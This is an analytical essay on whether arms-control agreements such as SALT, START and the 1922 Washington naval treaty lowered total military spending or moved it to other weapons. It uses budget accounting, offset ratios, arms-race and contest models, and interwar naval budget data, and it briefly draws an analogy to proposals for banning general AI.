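# Whether arms-control agreements cut total military spending or only reallocated it

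## How can we tell whether a treaty cut military spending or moved it?

Arms control, in which rival states agree to limit the weapons they build, keep or use, can save money on one weapon without cutting total military spending. A treaty that limits missiles seldom stops a government from buying bombers, so the money saved on missiles may pay for bombers. Governments have often presented arms control as a way to save money, on the grounds that a state that stops building a weapon stops paying for it. Proposals to ban general AI (AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work) but allow narrow AI (built for one task or a small family of tasks) raise the same doubt, since money saved on general AI may go to narrow AI.

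The doubt came up in the Oval Office in June 1972, just after President Richard Nixon signed two agreements with the Soviet Union from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). One held each side to two sites for anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles. The other froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. On June 6 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told reporters that he could not support the agreements if Congress refused money for a new missile submarine and other offensive weapons. According to the State Department's *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President’s Assistant*, a transcript of a White House tape, Secretary of State William Rogers reported that Laird wanted the B-1 bomber and the Trident submarine in return for supporting ratification. Nixon favored both weapons and objected only to bargaining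 for them openly. He recalled telling Republican leaders that the agreements limited the United States only where Congress would have refused the money anyway. Missile defense had passed by one vote, and he saw no chance of getting more of it approved.

Laird's demand and Nixon's remark lead to different conclusions about spending. If Laird got his weapons because of the agreements, money moved from missile defense to bombers and submarines. If Nixon was right about Congress, the agreements freed almost no money, and anything they added for the B-1 and Trident raised total spending. Nixon had a motive to say this, since he was trying to persuade conservatives that he had given nothing away. But he also remarked that "you can't talk this way in testimony," which suggests he meant it. Settling the matter would require knowing both the next year's budget and what Congress would have approved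 had the talks failed.

### Kinds of limit, and what they are for

The reference article *Arms Control and Arms Race* treats arms control as cooperation in which each side accepts restraints because the other does. Under this definition, a state that scraps weapons unilaterally is not practicing arms control, however much money it saves.

The Council on Foreign Relations, in *What Is Arms Control?*, separates agreements that limit the number of weapons from agreements that ban a type of weapon. For budgets, it helps to split the numerical limits into caps and reductions. A cap sets a ceiling, and if the ceiling is at or above what a state already owns, it can prevent only spending on future growth. The launcher freeze of 1972 was a cap. A reduction makes a state give up weapons it has already bought, so the savings come from crews, upkeep and replacements, and the state has to pay for the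 scrapping. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 required reductions in long-range nuclear weapons. A ban rules out a type of weapon entirely, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with sarin and mustard gas.

An agreement's limited class is the kind of weapon it caps, reduces or bans, and what that class includes can matter more than how strict the limit is. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed cutting troops and weapons in Europe. The Congressional Budget Office, in *Budgetary Effects of the President's Conventional Arms Proposal* (1989), estimated that this would save about $2 billion a year in personnel and operating costs, "if not offset by other policy changes." The proposal covered only forces between the Atlantic and the Urals, so the United States could have complied and still paid for more reserve troops at home, or for more ships and aircraft to carry an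 army back to Europe. The office warned that such decisions could erase the savings or even add to the budget.

*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, set out the three classic purposes of arms control: to make war less likely, to make it less destructive if it comes, and to make preparing for it cheaper. Budget figures can be used to test only the last of these, and a treaty that saved nothing may still have made war less likely. According to the Stimson Center, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn thought saving money was important but put it lower on his own list in 1967. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists disarmament, stability and advantage instead. A government seeking advantage tries to limit its rival's best weapons more tightly than its own, and it has no particular reason to end up with a smaller budget.

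*Arms Control and Arms Race* counts it as an economy when a state takes resources out of one kind of weapon and uses them "to promote security in other ways." By that definition, a treaty would meet the aim of saving money even if the state moved every dollar to other weapons. The stricter test used here is whether the state spent less in total than it would have spent without the agreement.

### The no-treaty baseline

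The right way to judge a treaty's effect on military spending is to compare what a state spent with a no-treaty baseline, the best estimate of what it would have spent without the agreement. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which the staff of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote for the Moscow summit, recommended the same kind of comparison. They advised defenders of the agreement to compare it with "the situation we would face in the absence of agreement" and not with an ideal one.

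Comparing a state's budget before and after a treaty can overstate or understate the treaty's effect unless we also estimate what the state would have spent without it. Suppose a state spends 100 in the year it signs and 70 five years later. If a war ended in between and spending would have fallen to 74 anyway, the treaty saved 4, not 30. Suppose instead that the budget rises from 100 to 115. If rising tension would have pushed it to 125 without the treaty, the treaty saved 10 even though spending grew.

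Military budgets fell dramatically in the decade after START, but the European Parliamentary Research Service, in *Arms control, total warhead numbers, defence expenditure*, attributes part of the fall to easier relations and Russia's deep economic crisis. It also notes that Washington and Moscow eliminated many thousands of warheads in 1991 and 1992 outside the treaties. Critics of arms control argue more generally that states reach agreements most easily when politics is calm, which is when they need them least. If so, treaties will tend to coincide with falling budgets even where the treaty had no effect on the budget.

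This objection can be partly answered, because treaties can themselves improve relations. The European Parliamentary Research Service argues that START and its successor, New START, may have let both countries cut further than they otherwise would have, because each could count on the other to do the same. In 1989 the Congressional Budget Office noted that Bush's proposal for Europe required far larger cuts from the Soviet side than from NATO. If Washington then felt safer, it might also shrink forces the treaty didn't cover, saving much more than the treaty's direct cuts would. Crediting the whole fall in spending to better relations therefore understates the treaty's effect, while crediting it all to the treaty overstates it, so a fair estimate is usually a range.

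Estimates of a treaty's savings also depend on which spending plan is used as the baseline. Robert Reischauer (1991), then director of the Congressional Budget Office, told the Senate that START would save at most a few hundred million dollars a year compared with the administration's current plan, but nearly $7 billion a year compared with its plan of January 1990. The newer plan already had fewer bombers and submarines. If the administration had cut them because it expected the treaty, the larger figure is closer to the truth, but it may have cut them because money was short. Reischauer could not say how much each reason had contributed.

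A baseline also requires an assumption about what the rival would have done without the treaty. In the 1980s the Congressional Budget Office estimated that matching a Soviet buildup beyond SALT-type limits could add tens of billions of dollars to American costs. Avoiding that cost counts as a saving only if the Soviet Union would otherwise have built the weapons and the United States would have matched them. Kissinger's staff acknowledged the same problem in 1972, writing that the Soviets had perhaps never intended to exceed their current numbers.

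### Reading a defense budget

American figures usually come as budget authority, the legal permission to spend that Congress grants in a year. The government may then take several years to pay out the money, for example six years for a submarine. Cancelling the submarine cuts budget authority at once but cash payments only gradually, so the same treaty can seem to have a large effect on budget authority and a small one on cash payments.

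Constant prices are adjusted for inflation so that amounts from different years can be compared. If a budget grows from 100 to 104 while prices rise by 10 percent, the government can buy about 5 percent less. The Congressional Budget Office's *Budgetary and Military Effects of a Treaty Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe* reports budget authority in constant 1990 dollars. Reischauer gave START's costs in 1992 dollars, so a reader has to convert one set before comparing them.

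The answer also depends on which spending is counted. A navy can stop spending on battleships but keep the same budget by buying aircraft instead. Its budget can also fall while total defense spending stays the same, because the army gets the money. A treaty's supporters can cite battleship spending and its critics total spending, and both will have correct figures. Counting weapons is even more misleading. Reischauer estimated that cutting strategic (long-range) warheads by more than 90 percent would reduce nuclear spending by only about a third. Cleaning up nuclear waste would cost the same as before, and the mobile launchers that would survive an attack are expensive.

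### The accounting

Once there is a baseline, the effect of an agreement on total spending comes down to one line of arithmetic:

$$\Delta T = -P + M + C + H + B$$

ΔT is the change in total spending relative to the no-treaty baseline, and P is the spending the agreement prevented, including any savings outside the limited class. The other four terms are spending the agreement caused.

M is money moved to unrestricted weapons, as Laird wanted. It includes only money that moved because of the agreement. If Congress would have bought the B-1 anyway, that spending is part of the baseline. Money can also go to whatever the limit still permits. The 1972 treaty allowed a missile-defense site around Washington. Nixon said he had never wanted to build it, but he urged congressional leaders to fund it, arguing that leaving it unbuilt after negotiating for it would send Moscow the wrong signal. It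 is hard to say how much of that money to attribute to the treaty, since an earlier plan had included such a site.

C is compliance cost, the cost of destroying weapons, hosting inspections and checking the other side. Which costs to include is a matter of judgment. In *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990), the Congressional Budget Office left out the destruction of chemical weapons because the United States seemed certain to destroy them anyway. It also left out the retirement of old nuclear submarines, but counted the cost of cutting out their missile tubes, which only the treaty required. Compliance costs come mostly in the first years, before the savings have built up, so an agreement that saves money over a decade can raise spending at the start.

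H is hedge spending, which lets a state rebuild quickly if the agreement fails. In 1972 Kissinger's staff wanted to keep developing a defense for missile silos so it would be ready to deploy when the five-year freeze ran out. B is the cost of bargaining chips, weapons that a government funds or keeps at least partly so it can give them up in a negotiation. *Time* used the phrase this way in the 1970s, when *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* described the administration's wish for new weapons to get the talks moving again. Governments spend this money before anyone signs, so a comparison that starts at the signing will miss it.

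The offset ratio puts the caused spending over the prevented spending:

$$r = \frac{M + C + H + B}{P}$$

A ratio of 0 means a pure cut, 1 means a pure reallocation, and anything above 1 means the treaty raised total spending. Suppose a state would have spent 100 without a treaty. The treaty prevents 20 of that spending, but the state spends 12 more on other weapons and 3 on compliance, and nothing on hedges or bargaining chips. The total is 100 − 20 + 12 + 3 = 95, and the ratio is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75, so three-quarters of the apparent saving went back into the budget.

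An outsider sees only the 95, and perhaps the 12 and the 3. The 20 is an estimate, and the verdict depends on it. If the legislature would have refused part of that 20 in any case, the same observed budget gives a different answer:

| Spending prevented | No-treaty baseline | Observed total | Change in total | Offset ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 95 | −5 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 95 | 95 | 0 | 1.0 |
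| 10 | 90 | 95 | +5 | 1.5 |

If the treaty prevented nothing, the ratio is undefined, and we can only look at the change in total military spending. Nixon described a situation close to this in 1972.

### Where the evidence comes from

Budget histories track actual spending in the years around a treaty, ideally broken down by service and weapon. They can show that spending on one class of weapon fell as spending on another rose, but they cannot by themselves show that the treaty was the reason. Historians also have to use war plans, votes and the rival's behavior to argue what spending would have been without the treaty.

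Unlike a budget history, an official cost estimate projects a treaty's savings against an explicit baseline, usually before the treaty takes effect. In testimony as the Warsaw Pact was changing, the Congressional Budget Office separated the minimum cuts that the treaties required from the larger cuts that Congress might choose as the threat faded, a distinction that is hard to make in a budget history. But an estimate only forecasts what a government could save, so it cannot show what the government later did with the money.

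Statistical studies compare many states and years, with and without agreements, and try to hold income, wars and rivals' spending constant. This breadth reduces the influence of any one unusual country or decade. But states choose when to sign, and if they sign when they already expect to spend less, the agreements will look more effective than they were unless the researcher can measure that expectation.

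If an agreement was holding military spending down, spending should rise after it lapses. But states also tend to abandon limits when relations worsen, which would raise budgets anyway. The size of any rise also depends on what states choose to do once the limit ends. The Congressional Budget Office (2020) examined what might happen if New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired. According to Defense News (*CBO: US nuclear weapons budget could skyrocket if Russia treaty ends*, 2020), the possible effect on the Pentagon ranged from no added cost, if Washington kept its existing plans, to $439 billion plus $28 billion a year in upkeep, if it chose a large expansion.

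## Why might a limit on one weapon lower, keep or raise the total?

The effect of a limit on a military budget depends on how governments react to it. Economists' and strategists' theories of those reactions imply different offset ratios. They disagree mainly about what determines the size of a military budget.

### A fixed budget

In the simplest theory, a government and its legislature settle on a total for defense, by habit or as a share of national income, and the armed services divide it among themselves. If a treaty stops the navy from buying battleships, the services spend the money on something else and the offset ratio is 1. Game theorists study a formal version called a Blotto contest, which *Multi-battle contests over complementary battlefields* defines as a contest in which each side spreads a fixed budget over several battlefields. If one battlefield is closed, the money that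 would have gone there can go only to the others.

If this theory is right, total spending after a treaty should be the same as it would have been without one, and money cut from the limited class of weapons should go to others. Compliance costs should come out of the money for those other weapons, since the total budget doesn't grow to cover them.

Samuel Huntington's *Arms Races* (1958) describes military funds shifting between services in Germany before the First World War. Huntington thought states could seldom afford two arms races at once. When Germany's land race with France slackened in the mid-1890s, Germany began a naval race with Britain, and the navy's needs held back the army for the next decade. When the naval race slackened in 1912, the money went back to the army. No treaty prompted either switch, but both show that services compete for funds. A government can still change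 total spending while moving money between them.

The theory is weakest over long periods, because a treaty may change the politics that set the total. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, advocates of disarmament hope that agreements will weaken the lobbies that profit from military spending and free money for social purposes. Kagan, Tishler and Weiss (2008), in *An Evaluation of Strategic Arms Limitation Agreements Model*, do not assume a fixed total. In their model of an arms race between unequal rivals, which they apply to Israel and Syria, each government divides its resources between civilian consumption and security, so money saved on one weapon can leave the military budget. They also estimate the cost of reaching an agreement. If one side has to pay the other to accept limits, that payment reduces the savings.

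### Spending as a response to threat

The English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson treated military spending as a reaction to a rival's. In his model, a state's spending x changes over time according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g$$

where y is the rival's spending, k is how strongly the state reacts to it, a is the restraint that comes from the cost of its own weapons, and g stands for grievances and ambitions that do not depend on what the rival spends. The rival has a matching equation. Spending settles where the change is zero, at x = (ky + g)/a. Intriligator (1964), in *Some simple models of arms races*, recast the model as a pair of reaction curves, each giving one side's best level of arms for any level on the other side.

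Suppose a is 1, k is 0.5 and g is 50 for both states. Each then spends 50 plus half of what the other spends, and both settle at 100. If a treaty removes 10 from what each would have spent regardless of the other, g falls to 40 and both settle at 80. The treaty directly prevents 10 of the 20 that each state saves, and the other 10 disappears because its rival is also spending less. The offset ratio is 0, and some of the saving falls outside the limited class.

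That implies that spending on unrestricted weapons should fall after a treaty, contrary to the fixed-budget theory. The fall should take several years, as each government sees the other's lower budgets and adjusts its own.

The same model predicts higher total spending if an agreement leaves one side feeling less safe. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes recent scholarship arguing that Washington used the SALT talks to try to limit Soviet advantages, especially in numbers, while leaving its own strengths in high technology unrestricted. These included counterforce weapons, which can destroy the other side's nuclear forces. If so, Soviet planners had reason to spend more on whatever the agreements still allowed.

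A limit on one state's weapons can also save its rival money. Huntington distinguished races between similar forces, such as two battle fleets, from races between forces that oppose each other, such as bombers and the fighters that defend against them. If one state gives up missile interceptors, its rival needs fewer missiles to get through, a saving that doesn't appear in the first state's budget.

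Governments react to the threat they perceive, which may be far from the real one. Huntington notes that in 1914 the Germans thought the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French thought the German army had 134,000 more. In 1909 Britain ordered four extra battleships because it wrongly suspected Germany of building secretly. In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force an extra $900 million partly because of reports of Soviet aircraft production that officials later called greatly exaggerated. An agreement that let each side count the other's weapons might prevent such spending even if it banned very little.

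The National Institute for Public Policy's *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (2021) disputes that arms races work by action and reaction. Some of Huntington's own cases support the objection. The United States expanded its navy in the 1880s and 1890s for reasons apparently unrelated to any other power, and Britain sized its battleship fleet against its rivals' but its cruiser fleet to the needs of its empire. A treaty that restrains a rival should have little effect on spending that isn't a response to that rival. Intriligator also noted that simple arms race models leave out strategy and constraints such as a limited budget.

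A ban can even raise spending that does not depend on the rival. In a chapter on arms rivalry, the economists Charles Anderton and John Carter supplement Richardson's model with a rational-choice model that brings economics and security together. A limit can make security more expensive. Suppose a government wants 50 units of striking power, whatever anyone else has, and a unit costs 1 with missiles and 2 with bombers. A ban on missiles raises its spending from 50 to 100, an offset ratio of 2. A government that only wants to match its rival need not spend more, because the ban weakens both.

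### Contests for a prize

Economists also model arming as a contest, in which rivals spend money to win something that both want, such as influence over a region. Let the prize be worth V to each of two equal rivals, and let each side's chance of winning equal its share of total spending. A side that spends x against a rival's y can expect

$$V\frac{x}{x+y} - x$$

One more dollar raises a side's expected winnings by Vy/(x + y)², so each side keeps spending until that amount falls to one dollar. When the rivals are equal, x equals y, so V/(4x) = 1 and each side spends V/4. For a prize of $100, each spends $25 and has an even chance of winning, the same chance as if both had spent almost nothing.

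If both sides can choose between two interchangeable weapons, missiles and bombers, and a dollar of missiles provides as much force as two dollars of bombers, both buy only missiles. A treaty that bans missiles halves the force each side gets for its money. Because this affects both sides equally, their chances depend on spending exactly as before. Each side still spends 25, now on bombers, so the total doesn't change.

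If the two weapons decide separate prizes, a ban on one lowers total spending instead. Suppose missiles decide a prize worth wV and bombers one worth (1 − w)V. With w at 0.6 and V at 100, each side spends 15 on missiles and 10 on bombers. A ban on missiles removes the 15, or wV/4. Bomber spending stays at 10 because extra bombers don't help win the prize that missiles decided.

The effect of a ban therefore depends on how well the unrestricted weapon substitutes for the banned one. This explains why, as Ferguson (1961) remarked in an early economic study, *Mechanics of some limited disarmament measures*, banning an inefficient weapon that nobody uses can still matter. In the example with interchangeable weapons, nobody buys bombers before missiles are banned. A treaty banning only missiles saves nothing because spending moves to bombers, but a treaty that also bans bombers saves all of that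 spending. Ferguson also found that a measure has a greater effect when it limits a broader class of weapons.

Most real weapons fall between these extremes. Arbatskaya and Mialon (2010), in *Multi-activity contests*, analyzed contests in which each side can use several kinds of effort, or "arms". They showed that restricting one arm raises total effort on the others if and only if it makes the contest more even. A restriction also tends to lower total spending, because the outcome then responds less sharply to effort.

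The two effects can work in opposite directions. Suppose an army's strength is the square root of the product of its tank and aircraft spending, so it needs both. Two equal rivals competing for a prize of 100 each spend 12.5 on each weapon. Suppose instead that one side has much better tanks and wins 80 percent of the time when both spend the same. The weaker side then has less reason to spend and the stronger has less need to, so each spends only 8 on each weapon. A ban on tanks removes the advantage. Each side raises its aircraft spending from 8 to 12.5, but its total falls from 16 to 12.5. If the side with better tanks had won 90 percent of the time, each side would have spent 9 in total before the ban, and the ban would have raised that to 12.5.

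Weapons can also add to each other's strength without depending on each other. Hausken (2020) found in *Additive multi-effort contests* that in some such contests, giving the players extra kinds of effort lowers their total spending. Banning a weapon can therefore raise total spending. Suppose a navy's strength is its spending on ships plus four times the square root of its spending on mines, so the first few mines add much more strength for the money than later ones. Each side spends 4 on mines and 17 on ships. If a treaty bans mines, each side spends 8 more on ships to replace them, and its total rises from 21 to 25.

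| Contest for a prize of 100 | Spending per side before the ban | Spending per side after the ban | Offset ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable weapons, better one banned | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| Separate prizes of 60 and 40, first weapon banned | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| Tanks banned, one side's tanks won 80 percent | 16 | 12.5 | 0.56 |
| Tanks banned, one side's tanks won 90 percent | 9 | 12.5 | 1.78 |
| Mines banned, ships allowed | 21 | 25 | 2 |
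| Ships banned, mines allowed | 21 | 12.5 | 0.5 |

One could test the contest theory by ranking the unrestricted weapons by how well they replace the banned one, then checking whether the closest substitutes gained the most spending. The theory also ties spending to the value of the prize, so a political settlement should cut spending on every weapon at once. Argentina and Chile, for example, agreed in 1902 to limit their navies and to send their remaining border disputes to arbitration. If their naval spending fell afterwards, the border settlement could explain the drop as well as the naval limits could.

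### How a cap can raise the total

Che and Gale's *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998) models two lobbyists competing for the same government favor, such as a contract. The lobbyist who spends more wins, and neither gets their money back, which economists call an all-pay contest. Suppose the contract is worth 10 to one lobbyist and 5 to the other.

The weaker lobbyist will never spend more than 5, so the stronger one could win for certain by spending just over 5, but would rather win for less. Neither can settle on a predictable amount, because the other could then beat it by a dollar. In equilibrium the stronger lobbyist spends anything from 0 to 5 with equal likelihood, or 2.5 on average. The weaker one gives up and spends nothing half the time, and otherwise spends anything from 0 to 5, so its average is 1.25. Expected total spending is therefore 3.75, and the stronger lobbyist wins three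 times out of four. With values v₁ and v₂, where v₁ is the larger, the general formula is

$$\frac{v_2(v_1+v_2)}{2v_1} = \frac{5 \times 15}{20} = 3.75$$

If a law caps each lobbyist's spending at 2.4, the stronger one can no longer scare off the weaker one with the prospect of a large bid. If both spend 2.4, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 2.5 to the weaker lobbyist, slightly more than it costs. Anyone who spends less is certain to lose, so both spend the full 2.4 and the total rises to 4.8. On average, the stronger lobbyist spends slightly less than before, and the weaker one spends almost twice as much.

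When two lobbyists compete for a contract, a cap on spending raises the total only if it falls within a certain range. If they value the contract at 10 and 5, a cap between 1.875 and 2.5 raises the total, a lower cap reduces it, and a cap between 2.5 and 5 leaves the expected total at 3.75. The two values must also differ, and at 10 and 9 the range that raises the total shrinks to between 4.275 and 4.5. A cap can also draw in new competitors. In the first example, a third lobbyist who valued the contract at 4.5 would spend nothing without a cap, but under a cap of 1.4 all three can profitably spend the limit, for a total of 4.2.

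Arming resembles lobbying in one important way, because a state does not get its money back if it loses an arms race. Che and Gale suggested that their results also apply to research contests, where a limit on each competitor's spending could raise total spending and bring an innovation sooner. But in their model the side that spends slightly more wins everything, which describes military power poorly. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, showed that a cap no longer raises total spending when spending more only improves the odds, as in the contest for V described earlier. An arms treaty also usually caps one class of weapon and leaves the rest of the budget free, whereas Che and Gale's cap covers everything a lobbyist spends. The tank example is closer to a treaty, and there the total rises only when the ban removes a large enough advantage.

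Treaties are also less rigid than the cap in the model. Kaplan and Wettstein (2005), in a comment also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, showed that a cap has no effect if lobbyists can exceed it at a smoothly rising cost, such as a growing risk of punishment. Che and Gale replied in 2006 that a cap can still raise spending if it narrows the gap between the rivals. For arms control, their argument implies that any rise should come mostly from the weaker state and follow agreements that reduce a stronger state's lead, not agreements between rivals who were already equal.

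### Schelling and Brodie on saving money

Thomas Schelling doubted that lower spending was a good test of arms control. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005), he complained that officials talked as though disarmament "can only save money," when under the new thinking it could cost more. That thinking aimed to make a surprise attack less tempting by protecting the forces that would strike back. Forces that can survive an attack, for example by hiding or staying on the move, may cost more than the vulnerable ones they replace. Schelling therefore left open whether rivals should negotiate for more arms, fewer arms or different arms. *Strategy and Arms Control*, his 1961 book with Morton Halperin, also allowed that arms control might call for more of some weapons.

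Schelling thought savings were possible because both sides might want to avoid spending that cancels out, the waste that the contest model describes. But where an agreement aims at stability, by his argument spending on submarines, mobile missiles and warning systems should rise as spending on more vulnerable weapons falls, so the total could rise or fall.

Bernard Brodie, another early nuclear strategist, put more emphasis on saving money. According to Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *On the Objectives of Arms Control* (2018), Brodie argued in 1976 that the chance of war between the superpowers was already extremely low and that arms control could do little to change it. He also argued that making a war less destructive would require very small arsenals, so saving money was the most achievable aim. His main example was the treaty limiting missile defenses, which spared taxpayers an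 expensive system that did not work well.

The disagreement depends largely on whether agreements can make war less likely. If they can, a treaty that raises spending may be worth the money, and Krepon remarks that savings would be worth nothing if the result were nuclear war. Brodie's example also has a weakness as evidence of savings, because the worse a weapon performs, the more likely the legislature would have refused to fund it anyway, as Nixon thought Congress would.

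Krepon accepts the missile-defense example but calls the savings from nuclear arms control "mostly ephemeral." He argues that treaties usually led to spending sprees, partly to win votes in the Senate and partly to exploit or counter loopholes. None of the models above includes this kind of domestic bargaining. If he is right, new money should appear around ratification and go to the weapons that skeptical legislators want, even if those weapons are poor substitutes for the banned ones.

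### Races in numbers and races in quality

Huntington thought an arms race's effect on the military budget depended on how the rivals were competing. In a quantitative race, each side builds more of what it already has, and a growing share of national resources moves from civilian to military use. In a qualitative race, each side replaces its old weapons with better ones, and the money moves mainly within the military. He concluded that qualitative races do not normally raise military budgets, even when the new weapons cost more, unless a government tries to keep the old ones too.

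His evidence came mostly from the Royal Navy. While ironclads were replacing wooden battleships, British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867. It fell again, from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, around the time Britain introduced the Dreadnought, an all-big-gun battleship that made earlier battleships obsolete. His American example was 1953 to 1956, when the armed forces adopted nuclear weapons and the military budget dropped considerably, then recovered only slightly.

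These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The Korean War ended in 1953, so American spending would probably have fallen whichever weapons the forces adopted. The second British series stops just before the naval scare of 1909, which led to four extra battleships. The Dreadnought also made older battleships obsolete, which gave Germany a chance to compete on more equal terms, and both countries then built many ships of the new type. A new weapon may therefore hold down spending while a navy retires its old ships, then raise it once rivals start building the replacement in large numbers.

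Huntington wrote that arms-control agreements exclude certain areas from the competition "and thereby direct that competition into other channels." Rivals respond to a limit on numbers by seeking better weapons, and to a limit on new technology by building more of the old ones. Combined with his view of budgets, this implies that capping numbers should hold total spending steady or lower it, while banning a new weapon could raise it. He warned that a ban on building and testing intercontinental missiles might set off a race in aircraft and bases. He also expected an effective anti-missile weapon to cost much less in the long run than a huge program of fallout shelters.

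Later formal work is more pessimistic about limits on numbers. In one model, defense bureaus choose between buying existing weapons and developing new ones, and a treaty that restricts purchases leads them to put more into research. Under some conditions, total spending rises. Commenting on that work in *Strategic arms limitation treaties and innovations in weapons technology*, Mackay (1981) called it ambitious and provocative, but noted that political economy still lacked a satisfactory model of how the executive, legislature and bureaucracy interact. One way to decide between this model and Huntington's view is to check whether research spending rises after a cap on numbers, and by more than purchases fall.

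Huntington also thought that states agree most easily on weapons that matter least to the balance between them. Britain and Germany failed to limit their navies before 1914 but managed it in 1935, when air power had become the decisive arm. If he was right, governments tend to limit weapons they already have a replacement in mind for, so past treaties will show more reallocation than a limit on a decisive weapon with no substitute would.

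## What happened to naval budgets after the Washington and London treaties?

Between 1922 and 1936 the leading naval powers strictly limited some kinds of warship and left others unlimited, so their budgets can show whether money saved on one weapon went to another. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy met in Washington in November 1921, during an expensive battleship race. According to Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1994), a shared wish to save money was a principal reason for the conference. The navy was the largest item in both the Japanese and American national budgets. Fanning thinks the United States could have afforded a naval race but Japan, and even Britain, could not. Governments that meet because they are short of money would probably have made some cuts anyway, so estimates of what they would have spent without the treaties should be lower.

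### What the 1922 treaty limited

The treaty covered aircraft carriers and capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers (which gave up armor for speed). The *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy, and Japan* (1922) set a ceiling on each country's total tonnage in both classes:

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
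| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

With a few exceptions, the five countries gave up the capital ships they were building and agreed to build new ones only as replacements. For the three largest navies, this meant a pause of about ten years in building capital ships. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

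The Washington treaty set no ceiling on the number or total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It limited only the individual ship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Britain had wanted this gap. *The Royal Navy, 1922-1930* (DesRosiers, 1966) quotes a cable in which Prime Minister David Lloyd George told the British delegation that if it failed to have submarines abolished, Britain must insist on "absolute freedom" to build ships below about 10,000 tons, even if the conference collapsed.

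The carrier ceiling left plenty of room to build. DesRosiers counts four British carriers in 1922, one American and one Japanese. Each country could also convert two condemned capital ships into carriers "to effect economy," in the treaty's words. Japan completed the battlecruiser *Akagi* and the battleship *Kaga* as carriers, according to notes in Warshipsresearch's *Japanese preliminary defence budget 1922-1923 reduced* (2022). Money already spent on capital ships thus helped to pay for carriers.

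### Spending in the 1920s

The table below compares naval spending with that of the other services. The British figures come from DesRosiers and are in millions of pounds, not adjusted for price changes. British prices were falling fast at the start, so the real drop in the first two years was smaller than it looks. The Japanese figures and the American totals come from O'Neil's *Interwar U.S. and Japanese National Product and Defense Expenditure* (2003) and are in constant prices (millions of 1934–36 yen and of 1937 dollars). O'Neil gives separate figures for each Japanese service only for equipment, which includes ships and aircraft. The American navy column shows congressional appropriations in millions of dollars, not adjusted for price changes. O'Neil estimates that American military prices barely changed between 1921 and 1929.

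| Year | Britain: navy | Britain: army | Britain: air | Japan: naval equipment | Japan: army equipment | Japan: all defense | US: navy | US: all defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 13.6 | 339 | 21 | 808 | 816 | 1,802 |
| 1922 | 58.5 | 50.2 | 9.0 | 254 | 22 | 660 | 540 | 825 |
| 1923 | 54.1 | 46.2 | 10.5 | 164 | 10 | 509 | 387 | 680 |
| 1924 | 55.7 | 43.9 | 14.6 | 127 | 10 | 463 | 340 | 636 |
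| 1925 | 60.0 | 44.8 | 15.5 | 215 | 11 | 490 | 346 | 603 |
| 1926 | 57.1 | 43.4 | 15.4 | 165 | 17 | 478 | 312 | 597 |
| 1927 | 57.1 | 43.9 | 15.1 | 159 | 17 | 526 | 356 | 634 |
| 1928 | 58.1 | 41.1 | 16.1 | 157 | 21 | 563 | 358 | 694 |
| 1929 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 16.9 | 168 | 15 | 574 | 385 | 768 |
| 1930 | 52.2 | 40.2 | 17.6 | 151 | 25 | 583 | 370 | 845 |

All three navies spent less after 1921. But spending in all three countries was also falling from wartime or postwar peaks, so estimating the treaties' effect requires a separate baseline for each.

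### Japan

Japan's planned naval budget fell by 45 percent between December 1920 and November 1922. In December 1920 the finance minister budgeted 498 million yen for the navy, 52 million more than the year before, according to the Evening Star (1920), a New Zealand newspaper. A Dutch naval staff note summarized by Warshipsresearch gives nearly the same figure for 1921–22, 499 million, and then 394 million for 1922–23. In July 1922 the draft for 1923–24 was 319 million, according to the Star (Christchurch) in *Japan's Navy* (1922). By November the Foreign Ministry was promising only 276 million, according to the Taranaki Daily News in *Smaller Navies* (1922).

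Nearly half of that fall came before anyone signed the treaty. In November 1921 the government cut the navy's estimate for the coming year from 479 million yen to 394 million. The finance minister said this would not affect the navy's plan to build eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, but the Dutch officers doubted it. Shipyards meanwhile kept launching capital ships and starting new ones. The government may have made the cut because it was short of money or because it expected the conference to succeed. If it was short of money, the cut belongs in the no-treaty baseline.

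The later cuts are easier to connect to the treaty. Japan's July 1922 draft took 140 million yen out of construction and maintenance but set aside 65 million for scrapping and rebuilding ships under the agreement. Compliance costs alone used up almost half of the first year's saving (an offset ratio of about 0.46). The navy also planned to cut about 14,000 officers and sailors. In 1925 the British navy minister told Parliament that Japan was paying discharged men's gratuities out of loans (Hansard 1925), so its ordinary naval budget may understate the cost of complying.

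The November figure is an example of one rival's restraint encouraging another's. The Japanese Foreign Ministry announced it before the treaty was in force, after Washington had given assurances that the American naval budget would follow the spirit of the conference.

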